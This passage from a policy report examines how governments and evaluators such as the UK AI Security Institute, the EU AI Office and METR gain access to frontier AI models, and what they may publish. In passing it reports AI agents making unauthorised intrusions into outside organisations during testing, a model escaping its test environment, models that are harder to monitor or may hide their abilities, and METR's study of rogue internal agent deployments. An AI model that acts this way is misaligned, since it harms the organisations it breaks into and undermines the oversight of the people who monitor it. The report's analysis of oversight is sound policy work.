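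Even if Protect Democracy won completely, much of the programme would stay secret. The group did not ask for the classified benchmark or threshold, and its narrowed request does not cover the names of participating developers or their models' test results. It did not sue the NSA, whose director has the most authority over which models are covered, and its claim against the Commerce Department names the export-control bureau, not CAISI. FOIA also covers only existing records. If officials chose a partner in a conversation and wrote down only the name, the court could order them to release the name but not to explain the choice.

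## The UK AI Security Institute and its memoranda

The British government has published its memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while the US government does not seem to have published the full texts of CAISI's five testing agreements. The British memoranda deal mostly with matters other than testing, such as using AI in public services, and they give the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) no enforceable right to test models. AISI also has no legal power to demand a model, so it tests the ones that developers agree to provide.

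### From the promises of 2023 to regular testing

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. At a summit at Bletchley Park that November, a larger group of developers, including Meta and xAI, agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release. None of these promises created a legal duty. Sunak also launched the AI Safety Institute that November, and it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

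The institute said that by May 2024 it had tested one frontier model before its release, but it did not name the model. MLex's *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* reports that the institute had tested 16 models by the end of its first year. That total probably includes models already on the market, because the institute also tested publicly available ones.

The trade association techUK (2024), summarising AISI's approach, explained that the tests were meant to give early warning of harm and that developers would still decide whether to release their models. Ministers did not set AISI up as a regulator.

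It is hard to tell which developers have kept their promises. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

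Narayan was more forthcoming in July, when he told Parliament that AISI had early access to recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. eWeek's report on his evidence, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026), does not list xAI or Meta among these developers. Those two may have shared models privately, but outsiders cannot check.

### The memorandum with Google DeepMind

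AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so DSIT signs agreements on its behalf. DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) has three parts, covering public services, scientific research and security. The promise that matters most for testing is in the security part, where Google DeepMind agrees to provide AISI with "priority technical access to its frontier models".

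The memorandum does not define "priority access". It could mean access before the public, access before other outside testers, or better support than an ordinary customer gets. Another clause promises British scientists "priority access" to research tools such as AlphaGenome, where the term has nothing to do with safety testing before a launch. Sunak's 2023 phrase "early or priority access" also suggests that early access and priority access are different.

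The memorandum does not mention unreleased models, a minimum testing period, reduced-safeguard versions or the raw chain of thought. Google DeepMind could give AISI a private API three days before a launch, with every filter on, and reasonably claim to have complied. This would fall well short of what AISI says it needs. AISI said in 2024 that it had considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are available earlier and closely resemble the final version. The memorandum neither requires nor rules out this approach.

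The wording is still firmer than much of the document, where Google DeepMind "may offer" engineers or "will explore" a product for government. The company also agrees to exchange more technical information with AISI, including signs that AI progress is accelerating. Such information could be as useful as access to a model, because a developer sees its own research speeding up long before it has anything to release.

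The memorandum lasts 36 months and is "voluntary, not legally binding", so DSIT could not sue Google DeepMind for withholding a model. It has no clause on trade secrets or on who may publish test results. Its only rules on handling information concern data protection. Both sides must follow privacy law and make a separate agreement before sharing personal data. Google DeepMind still has some protection, because in English law a duty of confidence can arise without a contract if the information is confidential in nature and the recipient knew, or should have known, that it was given in confidence. An official who received the design of an unreleased safety filter would find it hard to deny knowing that it was confidential.

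The memorandum also does not affect "existing or future binding agreements". A separate testing contract or NDA could therefore settle how long AISI may keep a model, what it must delete and whether the company can block a report. The public would learn much more about AISI's independence from such a contract, if one exists, than from the memorandum.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft

The memoranda with the other two developers are similar. DSIT signed the one with Anthropic in February 2025, mainly to explore how Claude models could improve public services. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the time that the company would continue to work closely with AISI, according to IT Pro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. OpenAI's memorandum, which followed in July 2025, also concentrates on adoption and investment, and includes a promise to share technical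 information with AISI. Neither memorandum is legally binding. Microsoft entered a partnership with AISI in May 2026, the same month as its agreement with CAISI.

Google DeepMind's memorandum contains the most explicit promise of model access of the three. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI gave AISI some of the deepest access on record during the joint work with CAISI in 2025, so the text of a memorandum does not reliably show what a company shares.

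A memorandum can also produce very little. UKTN's *No OpenAI trials have taken place since signing of UK MoU* (2026) reports that more than seven months after signing its memorandum with OpenAI, DSIT had run no trials under it. This finding concerned public services, not AISI's tests, which continued separately.

Combining these subjects creates a possible conflict of interest, because DSIT wants the companies' investment and technology and also runs the institute that looks for dangers in their models. Narayan told MPs in another answer carried by Parallel Parliament that by March 2026 Anthropic was developing an assistant for the government's website. The Google DeepMind memorandum has a clause about conflicts of interest in future procurement but none about conflicts in testing. There is no public evidence that DSIT's commercial interests have changed a test result.

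### What AISI publishes about a test

The AI Safety Institute set out its publication policy in its early days. It keeps the details of its methods confidential so that nobody can use them to manipulate a test, and it aims to publish a "select portion" of its results. It may withhold results that are proprietary, sensitive or related to national security. The policy does not specify who decides what counts as proprietary.

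AISI also limits what its own staff can see. It divides them into groups with named members, who can access only what they need. Every major developer and every pre-deployment test has a code name, so a stray message about a test should not reveal whose model it concerns. Contractors may also need access to some of this material. A DSIT procurement notice, *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*, sought an outside partner for research and evaluation work.

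AISI's report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview shows what the public can learn under this policy. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but did not release it to the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and published its findings six days after the announcement.

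The main test was a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% if the attempts were independent. But even one success shows that the model can carry out the whole attack, which is what defenders most need to know.

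A result like this helps banks and network operators decide how urgently to fix their systems without giving attackers a usable method. Publishing the complete transcripts would be more dangerous because they would show how the model got from each step to the next and could end up in later models' training data. AISI's policy allows it to withhold such material, and the case for secrecy here is strong.

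The case for confidentiality is weaker when results would only embarrass a company. When AISI publishes nothing about a model, outsiders cannot tell whether it found no problem, found one it considered too sensitive to mention, or never received the model. Publication can also come too late to inform early users. AISI and its US counterpart released their pre-deployment report on OpenAI's o1 on 18 December 2024, about two weeks after the model went on sale.

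### Asking for the rest under freedom of information law

Anyone can ask DSIT for AISI's records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. DSIT can refuse a request if an exemption applies, as agencies can in the United States. Two exemptions are particularly relevant to a developer's secrets.

Section 41 covers information that the department obtained from someone else, if that person could successfully sue for breach of confidence over its disclosure. The exemption is absolute, so the Act does not require officials to weigh the public interest. They still have to consider it, because a claim for breach of confidence fails if the public interest in disclosure is strong enough. The law starts from the position that people should keep confidences, so the requester has the harder task.

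Section 43 covers trade secrets and other information whose release would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests. Officials must release this information unless the public interest in withholding it is greater. Exemption 4, the US exemption for commercial information, has no equivalent balancing test, so a British requester can make a public-interest argument that Protect Democracy cannot.

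Suppose Google DeepMind tells AISI that a reduced-safeguard version of its model completed 60% of a simulated cyberattack. DSIT obtained the figure from the company in confidence, so section 41 would probably apply. If AISI measured the figure itself, DSIT would find it harder to argue that it had obtained the figure from someone else, and would probably turn to section 43. It would then have to explain why the company's commercial interests outweighed the public's interest in knowing about the danger. For a serious finding about hacking, DSIT might rely on the national security exemption instead.

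Someone could also request the testing contracts. In a 2006 case about an airport in Northern Ireland, a tribunal decided that a contract a public body has agreed is not normally information "obtained" from the other party. DSIT would therefore struggle to withhold a whole testing contract under section 41, though section 43 could still protect particular terms. The request would have to be narrow. The government refused a request for its legal agreements with Anthropic and several other organisations because answering it would have exceeded the Act's cost limit.

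No published refusal seems to concern an AISI model test. The nearest request about AISI involved a conference it was organising in San Francisco, and DSIT's *Response* (2024) records that the department released part of the information. A decision by the Information Commissioner, who rules on complaints about refusals, is a better guide to how DSIT treats companies' secrets. DSIT had withheld details of ministers' meetings with Amazon about an £8 billion investment. ICO's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT)* (2025) upheld its use of section 43 and of an exemption that protects the effective conduct of public affairs. A requester could argue that the public has a stronger interest in learning about a dangerous capability than about an investment negotiation, but nobody appears to have tested this argument.

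### The US request to go first

AISI's voluntary access failed at least once, in September 2026. On 1 September, Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5.1 was available to everyone, while Mythos 5.1, which had looser safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, went only to vetted users. The Financial Times reported that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1 before its release, although comparable American organisations had. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests.

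AISI could still use Fable 5.1 like any other customer, but that model's safeguards would block many of the requests a cyber tester needs to make. The American evaluator METR did take part in the external testing, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). In its announcement, Anthropic confirmed that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and said it was working with the US government to expand access. The announcement gave no reason for leaving AISI out.

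Politico provided a likely explanation on 24 September. Sophia Cai and Joseph Bambridge reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. They relied on two unnamed sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also handles much of the US review framework. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request is therefore fairly well supported, though no government seems to have published it.

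The American official said the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. This makes some sense, because early access gives defenders a head start and each additional tester slightly increases the risk of a leak. But AISI tests models to find their dangers, and US agencies could use its results. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and said AISI had more capacity overall than CAISI.

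The official also described the request as existing policy for "every new frontier model". AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's release in early September, which is consistent with that description only if the US review came first or the White House had agreed to an exception.

Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied with a request to wait for the US review. There is no clear public evidence that OpenAI withheld a model. Both companies declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test the companies' latest models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. However, the companies had launched those models on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, and the request Politico described was for a delay, not a permanent ban.

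The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position and that developers could again give AISI early access to their models. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried Reuters' account of the report, which included no confirmation from the administration or the companies. The reversal allows but does not require developers to share their models.

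Anthropic had given AISI an earlier Mythos model in April, when few others had it, so a poor relationship seems an unlikely reason for the change. If Politico's account is right, AISI needs the goodwill of both the US government and the developer, but its memoranda are with the developers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already warned in July that access to such models remained contentious, and that regulators need information about what the models can do.

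Britain's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). A government that hopes to receive the next model has good reason not to criticise the company that withheld the last one, which is another drawback of relying on goodwill. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called any British AI strategy that relies on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

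### Whether Parliament should require testing

In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that the government would legislate to make developers' voluntary commitments binding and to turn AISI into a body at arm's length from ministers. Neither had happened by September 2026. Narayan defended the voluntary system in his evidence of July 2026, but did not rule out a law. The question of whether to legislate became more pressing that summer, when AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during AISI's cyber tests, as the institute's *Incident Report* describes.

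Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Supporters of a legal duty also argue that it would apply equally to developers that have shared less, and that cooperating companies would no longer risk a delay their competitors avoid.

The best argument for the voluntary system is that it has sometimes given AISI more than a law might have, as in the joint work of 2025. A company facing a legal demand might hand over only what the statute specified, through its lawyers. This is a reason to draft any law carefully, and perhaps to keep voluntary cooperation alongside it. Voluntary cooperation does not help when a company withholds a model altogether.

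A separate private member's bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, would make it illegal to develop superintelligent AI in Britain. The government would also have to keep watch on systems that might lead to it, and place limits on them. Private members' bills seldom become law without the government's support.

A British testing law might not have given the institute access to Mythos 5.1. The obvious design would require developers to submit a model before offering it in Britain, but Anthropic was offering this one only to American organisations. Parliament could instead apply the duty to any company that does business in Britain. The US government could then forbid the transfer under export controls, which it used in June to cut off foreign users of Mythos 5. The company would then have to break either British or American law. Parliament would also have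 to decide whether the duty covered only the underlying model or the complete agent, with its tools and internet access.

A law giving AISI power to demand information from companies could reduce what the public learns. When Parliament gives a regulator this power, it often restricts what the regulator may disclose. Ofcom, the communications regulator, generally needs a business's consent to publish information obtained under its powers, unless publication serves one of its functions. Unlawful disclosure is a crime. The Freedom of Information Act also has an absolute exemption for information that another law forbids an authority to release. If Parliament copied this model for AISI, the institute could lawfully publish less than it can now, despite seeing more, unless the law also required it to report its main findings.

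## Laws that compel access in Europe and the United States

The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, demand a developer's documents, test its models and fine it for refusing. Britain has discussed such a law but has not passed one. California and New York require large developers to publish safety documents but don't give officials a right to test models. Three proposals before the US Congress would go further than these state laws.

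### Demands for documents and models

The European Commission enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, and it normally starts by asking for documents. *Article 91* lets it request the documentation that the Act requires developers to prepare, and any other information it needs to judge whether they comply. For models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations, this documentation includes the developer's own test methods and results. OpenAI once gave METR, an outside evaluator, only a general assurance about such results.

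A request for information must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before sending one. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the power to request information the foundation of enforcement, because the office cannot assess compliance without reliable information about a model.

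The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows this if the documents were not enough to show whether the developer complies, or if the office is investigating a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation, and may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

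The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing access alone, or for giving incomplete or misleading information. The Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of up to €600 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently, and must hear its side. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

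### How deep the access can go

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, then set detailed rules. The Commission may request access to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and tools to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may request any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. On paper, this is deeper access than outside evaluators were known to have had to any closed model in January 2026.

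The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission's decision must specify the components it wants and the deadline. The regulation does not mention model versions with reduced safeguards, but it forbids constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission could argue that a model's refusals are such a constraint when the aim is to measure what the model can do.

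The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging of the tests, to the extent needed to keep the evaluation confidential. Bucknall and colleagues had found no way to prove that an API's operator keeps no logs. A legal order makes secret logging much riskier for the developer, though it doesn't prove that no logs are kept. Switching off logging would also make it harder for the developer to notice that someone had stolen an evaluator's login.

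The evaluators with the most relevant experience may be the hardest for the Commission to appoint as experts. The Act requires experts to be independent of developers, and the Commission must consider whether a candidate shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether it has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo regularly work with the companies whose models the Commission would most want to test, though the regulation does not automatically disqualify them. The Commission can also draw on its scientific panel. A developer can object to an expert's independence or qualifications, but the Commission decides.

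### The duty of secrecy in Article 78

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78* imposes a duty of confidentiality on the Commission, national market surveillance authorities, the bodies that certify products, and anyone else involved in applying the Act. Experts appointed by the Commission must commit to the same duty and maintain suitable security. A private evaluator hired by a developer is instead bound mainly by its NDA.

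Article 78 protects intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. It also protects investigations, court proceedings, national security and classified information. A bad safety result may not meet the EU definition of a trade secret, but it could still be protected as confidential business information. Authorities may request only data strictly necessary for their work, and they must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it.

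Article 78 still allows some disclosure and sharing of information. It preserves the trade secrets directive's exceptions for journalism and for revealing wrongdoing in the public interest. Authorities may continue to exchange information and issue warnings. National authorities can share material in confidence with each other and the Commission, but the recipient must consult the authority that supplied it before disclosing it if disclosure would jeopardise public or national security. The Commission can also share secrets with regulators in other countries under a suitable confidentiality agreement. It is unclear whether the UK AI Security Institute would qualify, because ministers did not set it up as a regulator.

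Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours companies, because a company can often block access merely by claiming confidentiality, while officials may disclose information only where "strictly necessary". This misreads "strictly necessary", which in the Act limits what authorities may collect, not what they may disclose. The worry about confidentiality claims is reasonable, but the 2026 regulation partly addresses it. Once the Commission has opened formal proceedings, it can require a company to justify each claim, supply a redacted copy and briefly describe what it removed. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

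The Commission can also disclose material over a company's objection if it finds that the material is not confidential or that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. It must first give the company a week to object, then wait at least another week after issuing a reasoned decision, so that the company has time to ask a court to intervene.

Suppose the Commission's experts find that a model can complete 60% of a simulated cyberattack. Under an NDA like OpenAI's, the developer would own this confidential finding and could refuse permission to publish it. Under the AI Act, the developer could object to publication, but the Commission would decide whether the finding was confidential, subject to review by the courts. The Commission could perhaps publish the score and withhold the method, though Article 78 does not require it to publish either one.

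Members of the public can request Commission documents under a separate EU law, much as Americans use FOIA. The Commission may refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. EU courts have often let the Commission presume that its competition investigation files are confidential, and it would probably seek the same treatment for files on AI models.

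### What the Commission has done so far

Developers' obligations began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Article 78's confidentiality rules already applied during that year, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, so they covered what developers told the AI Office informally. In March, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quoted an official as saying that larger developers were hesitant to share information, although some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

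Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that they covered the security of models and how developers monitor their use. The requests also covered how much access developers give outside evaluators and what developers do with outside safety recommendations. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers received no request because they had already been in close dialogue with the Commission.

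Further questions concerned two incidents that summer, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The AI Office had judged the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

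Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The table shows the steps the Commission had taken by then.

| Step | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
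|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Discuss a developer's tests and safeguards informally | Regular use since 2025 |
| Request for information | Demand documents and answers, with fines for misleading ones | First used on 24 August |
| Evaluation | Test the model, or appoint experts to do so | None |
| Corrective measures | Require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
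| Fine | Impose up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None |

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice" and formal powers as something to use when these are not enough. Three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders, in an open letter summarised by Uuk, to use every enforcement step. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and say the EU needs more capacity to check them.

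### Whether the powers reach unreleased models

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but the law is less certain. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Both of the summer's incidents happened during testing, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents them as a test case for whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Lawyers disagree about the answer, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports.

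There are good arguments for a wider reading. According to the European Commission, developers must report a model in the most advanced group while still building it, so some duties begin before release. The 2026 regulation also allows urgent interim measures that prevent a model from reaching the market. These would be much less useful if the Commission could examine a model only once it was on sale. Bloomberg's sources suggested another approach, treating the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

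The Commission's position seems strongest for a model that the developer is about to offer in Europe, and weakest for one intended only for internal use. But even under the wider reading, the Act would not create a routine pre-deployment test, because it does not require developers to submit each new model and wait for a result. The Commission would need grounds to investigate and time to consult the board, and a developer could release a model before this process was finished.

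### Outside evaluators under the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closer to requiring routine tests. Signing is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The safety chapter requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators assess a model's systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, suitable information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets if they will see any. The developer must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks, far more than the week or less that Apollo and the UK institute had for testing Claude Sonnet 4.5.

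A developer may do without outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that has already been through the Code's risk assessment. The developer must be able to show, among other things, that the new model does not score higher on relevant capability tests and does not create materially different risks. The second is when the developer searched early for evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In either case, the developer must justify the omission in its report to the AI Office.

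Both exceptions are sensible, but the developer is the first to decide whether they apply. It compares its own models and judges whether a candidate evaluator is qualified, and the AI Office sees the reasoning when it receives the report, around the time of release. The second exception could matter a great deal in tests for biological weapons risk, because few evaluators have the necessary expertise and security.

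The Code also covers testing after release. Signatories should give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released versions, and to versions with the fewest safeguards, unless the model meets the "similarly safe" test. They should not retaliate against evaluators who obey certain rules, such as not misusing users' data and following the developer's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. That procedure should not normally delay publication by more than 30 business days. These terms resemble the safe harbour that outside researchers have asked for, and are more generous than an NDA that lets the developer refuse permission to publish indefinitely.

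Before release, contracts still have a lot of influence. Under the Code, developers have to give evaluators' reports to the AI Office only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. The office could probably get a missing report with a formal request under Article 91, since a private contract does not normally override a legal demand. The public has no such power and receives only summaries, where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The developer may remove sensitive commercial information from them, as well as details whose disclosure would weaken its safeguards.

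### Redactions in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

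A developer may redact what it publishes, on four conditions:

- The redaction must be necessary to protect trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law.
- The published version must describe the character of what is missing.
- It must also justify the redaction. Both explanations can be limited if a full one would reveal the secret.
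- The developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

The permitted reasons for redaction do not include embarrassment. If the developer in the earlier example removed the 60% score from its summary, it would have to write something like "cyber test result removed to protect trade secrets". Readers would then know that a result existed and could ask why it was a trade secret. They cannot do this when a private evaluator's report leaves out a finding without comment. However, nobody has to approve the redaction. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and the five-year rule preserves the evidence for such a case, but someone must first suspect that the redaction was improper.

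Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, and developers must report serious safety incidents to it. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul brought it close to California's law, including on the permitted reasons for redaction, the duty to explain redactions and the five-year rule. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 allowed redactions in the public copy of a developer's safety protocol. It also had a provision worth keeping, which let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division see the protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Officials could have checked whether a trade secret claim was honest without publishing the secret.

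### Three proposals in Congress

No federal statute yet requires developers to give the government their models. In December 2026, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compared three proposals that would change this. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Three US proposals would give the government access to models in different ways. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A developer that withheld information would risk being unable to release its model, which could be a stronger incentive to disclose than a fine. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. They could examine how a company uses a model internally, long before it has a version to submit, but they would probably also see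 plans and research unrelated to any test. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could evaluate a model without a fixed standard to judge it against.

Unless Congress changed them, the Trade Secrets Act and FOIA's Exemption 4 would protect much of what officials saw under any of the three. Exemption 4 could cover even documents a developer was forced to submit, because the *Argus Leader* test does not depend on whether the submission was voluntary. Congress would still need to specify whether the regulator must publish the results of its own tests.

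None of the proposals would override stronger state laws, so a developer might have to give federal evaluators a model and also publish its redacted documents in California.

### What compulsion changes

The main argument for compulsion is that a developer can no longer stop a test by refusing to take part. The UK institute could do little when it did not receive Mythos 5.1, but the Commission could fine a developer that refused. Evaluators who work for the Commission can also report bad results to it without the developer's approval.

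However, the power to withhold results passes from the developer to the government. CAISI's reports stopped because the White House wanted them to, not because a developer objected. The Commission is further removed from the American companies it regulates than the White House is, but it wants investment in Europe and good relations with Washington. If the aim is to inform the public, a duty to publish the main findings matters as much as a right of access.

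Opponents argue that compulsion makes companies less candid, because a formal demand could not easily reproduce the informal cooperation that OpenAI gave the UK institute in 2025. To limit this effect, the AI Act requires the Commission to consider a developer's commitments, including those in the Code, when it sets a fine. Cooperation also spared some developers the August requests, because they were already in close dialogue.

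The evidence on candour is thin, but it does not clearly favour voluntary arrangements. Large developers were already hesitant to share information with the AI Office in March 2026, before it could fine them. The prospect of fines may explain some of this hesitation, but waiting for developers to volunteer information had not worked well. OpenAI's openness with the UK institute may also be partly due to the institute's technical expertise, and a regulator could hire experts too.

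The objection that compelled access exposes secrets to more people is stronger. A Commission evaluation could expose a model's weights to AI Office staff, outside experts and their computer systems. If formal proceedings follow, the outside lawyers and technical advisers of the developer under investigation can read unredacted documents that other companies supplied. They may not share these documents with the developer, and they must tell the Commission if they take a job with the developer or another company in the same market within three years of the investigation's end. Even so, each additional person or system is another possible source of a leak, and Article 78 cannot restore the secrecy of leaked weights.

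The Commission can reduce this risk by requesting only the access a test needs. Evaluators who need the weights could work with them on the developer's servers instead of receiving a copy, with logging of the questions turned off but a record kept of who connected and when. For many questions about dangerous capabilities, API access to a version with reduced safeguards would be enough. The case for demanding the weights is strongest when the Commission suspects that a model is hiding its abilities or that the developer has submitted a different version from the one it sells.

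## METR and the approval of what it publishes

Unlike the European Commission, METR cannot fine a developer for refusing access, so it sees only what companies agree to show it. In return, companies have usually had some power over what METR publishes. METR normally discloses these terms, so outsiders can follow how they changed between 2025 and late 2026. Over that period, METR gained more control over its conclusions but also relied more on evidence its readers could not see.

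### How METR keeps secrets

Companies have little reason to show METR sensitive information unless they trust METR to protect it. In its February 2026 account of its precautions, METR describes six confidentiality levels, from public to "internally siloed". The levels apply to METR's funding, policy work and relationships with developers as well as to models. Staff use them as prefixes on documents and Slack channels, so nobody has to remember how sensitive something is.

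Information about unreleased models is among the most restricted that METR handles. Only the researchers evaluating a model can generate or read its outputs. METR's agent software is public, and all its core staff can see the code that analyses results, but METR makes a secret copy of both for each evaluation. Otherwise, other people could see changes made to suit a new model and infer that a test was under way.

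New staff practise answering sensitive questions in one-to-one training. METR logs and reviews slips and near misses, and encourages staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated Slack channel. It also limits most services to approved devices and escalates security alerts that stay unresolved for 12 hours.

Staff have to decline to answer even when they have nothing to hide, because a truthful denial about one company would make a "no comment" about another revealing.

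General remarks can cause the same problem. Under its policy, METR lets staff say that it found one company's model better than another's at autonomous tasks, but asks them to avoid saying, outside official communication, that no company has anything close to being able to do a particular task. A listener who knows that METR sees unreleased models could reasonably take such a remark as information about those models.

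A forecast can also reveal confidential information. Suppose a public prediction market puts the chance that an AI will pass some test by June at 30%, and a METR researcher has just watched an unreleased model pass it. If the researcher bets heavily on yes under their own name, anyone who knows where they work has reason to suspect that such a model exists. An anonymous bet may still move the price. If the researcher forecasts often, skipping only this question might reveal something too, so it is safer not to forecast on the subject at all.

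These restrictions keep the material from colleagues who might have spotted a mistake. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it at first let only a small team read the draft. Later it was able to share information about the report with the rest of its core staff.

### Four companies and one public report

In early 2026 METR tried an arrangement under which companies could remove facts from a report but had no right to approve the report itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR assessed each company as a whole, so the timetable did not depend on a product launch.

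Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was progressing. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which non-public facts METR could disclose, and could have facts removed or made anonymous. Finally, METR wrote the public report.

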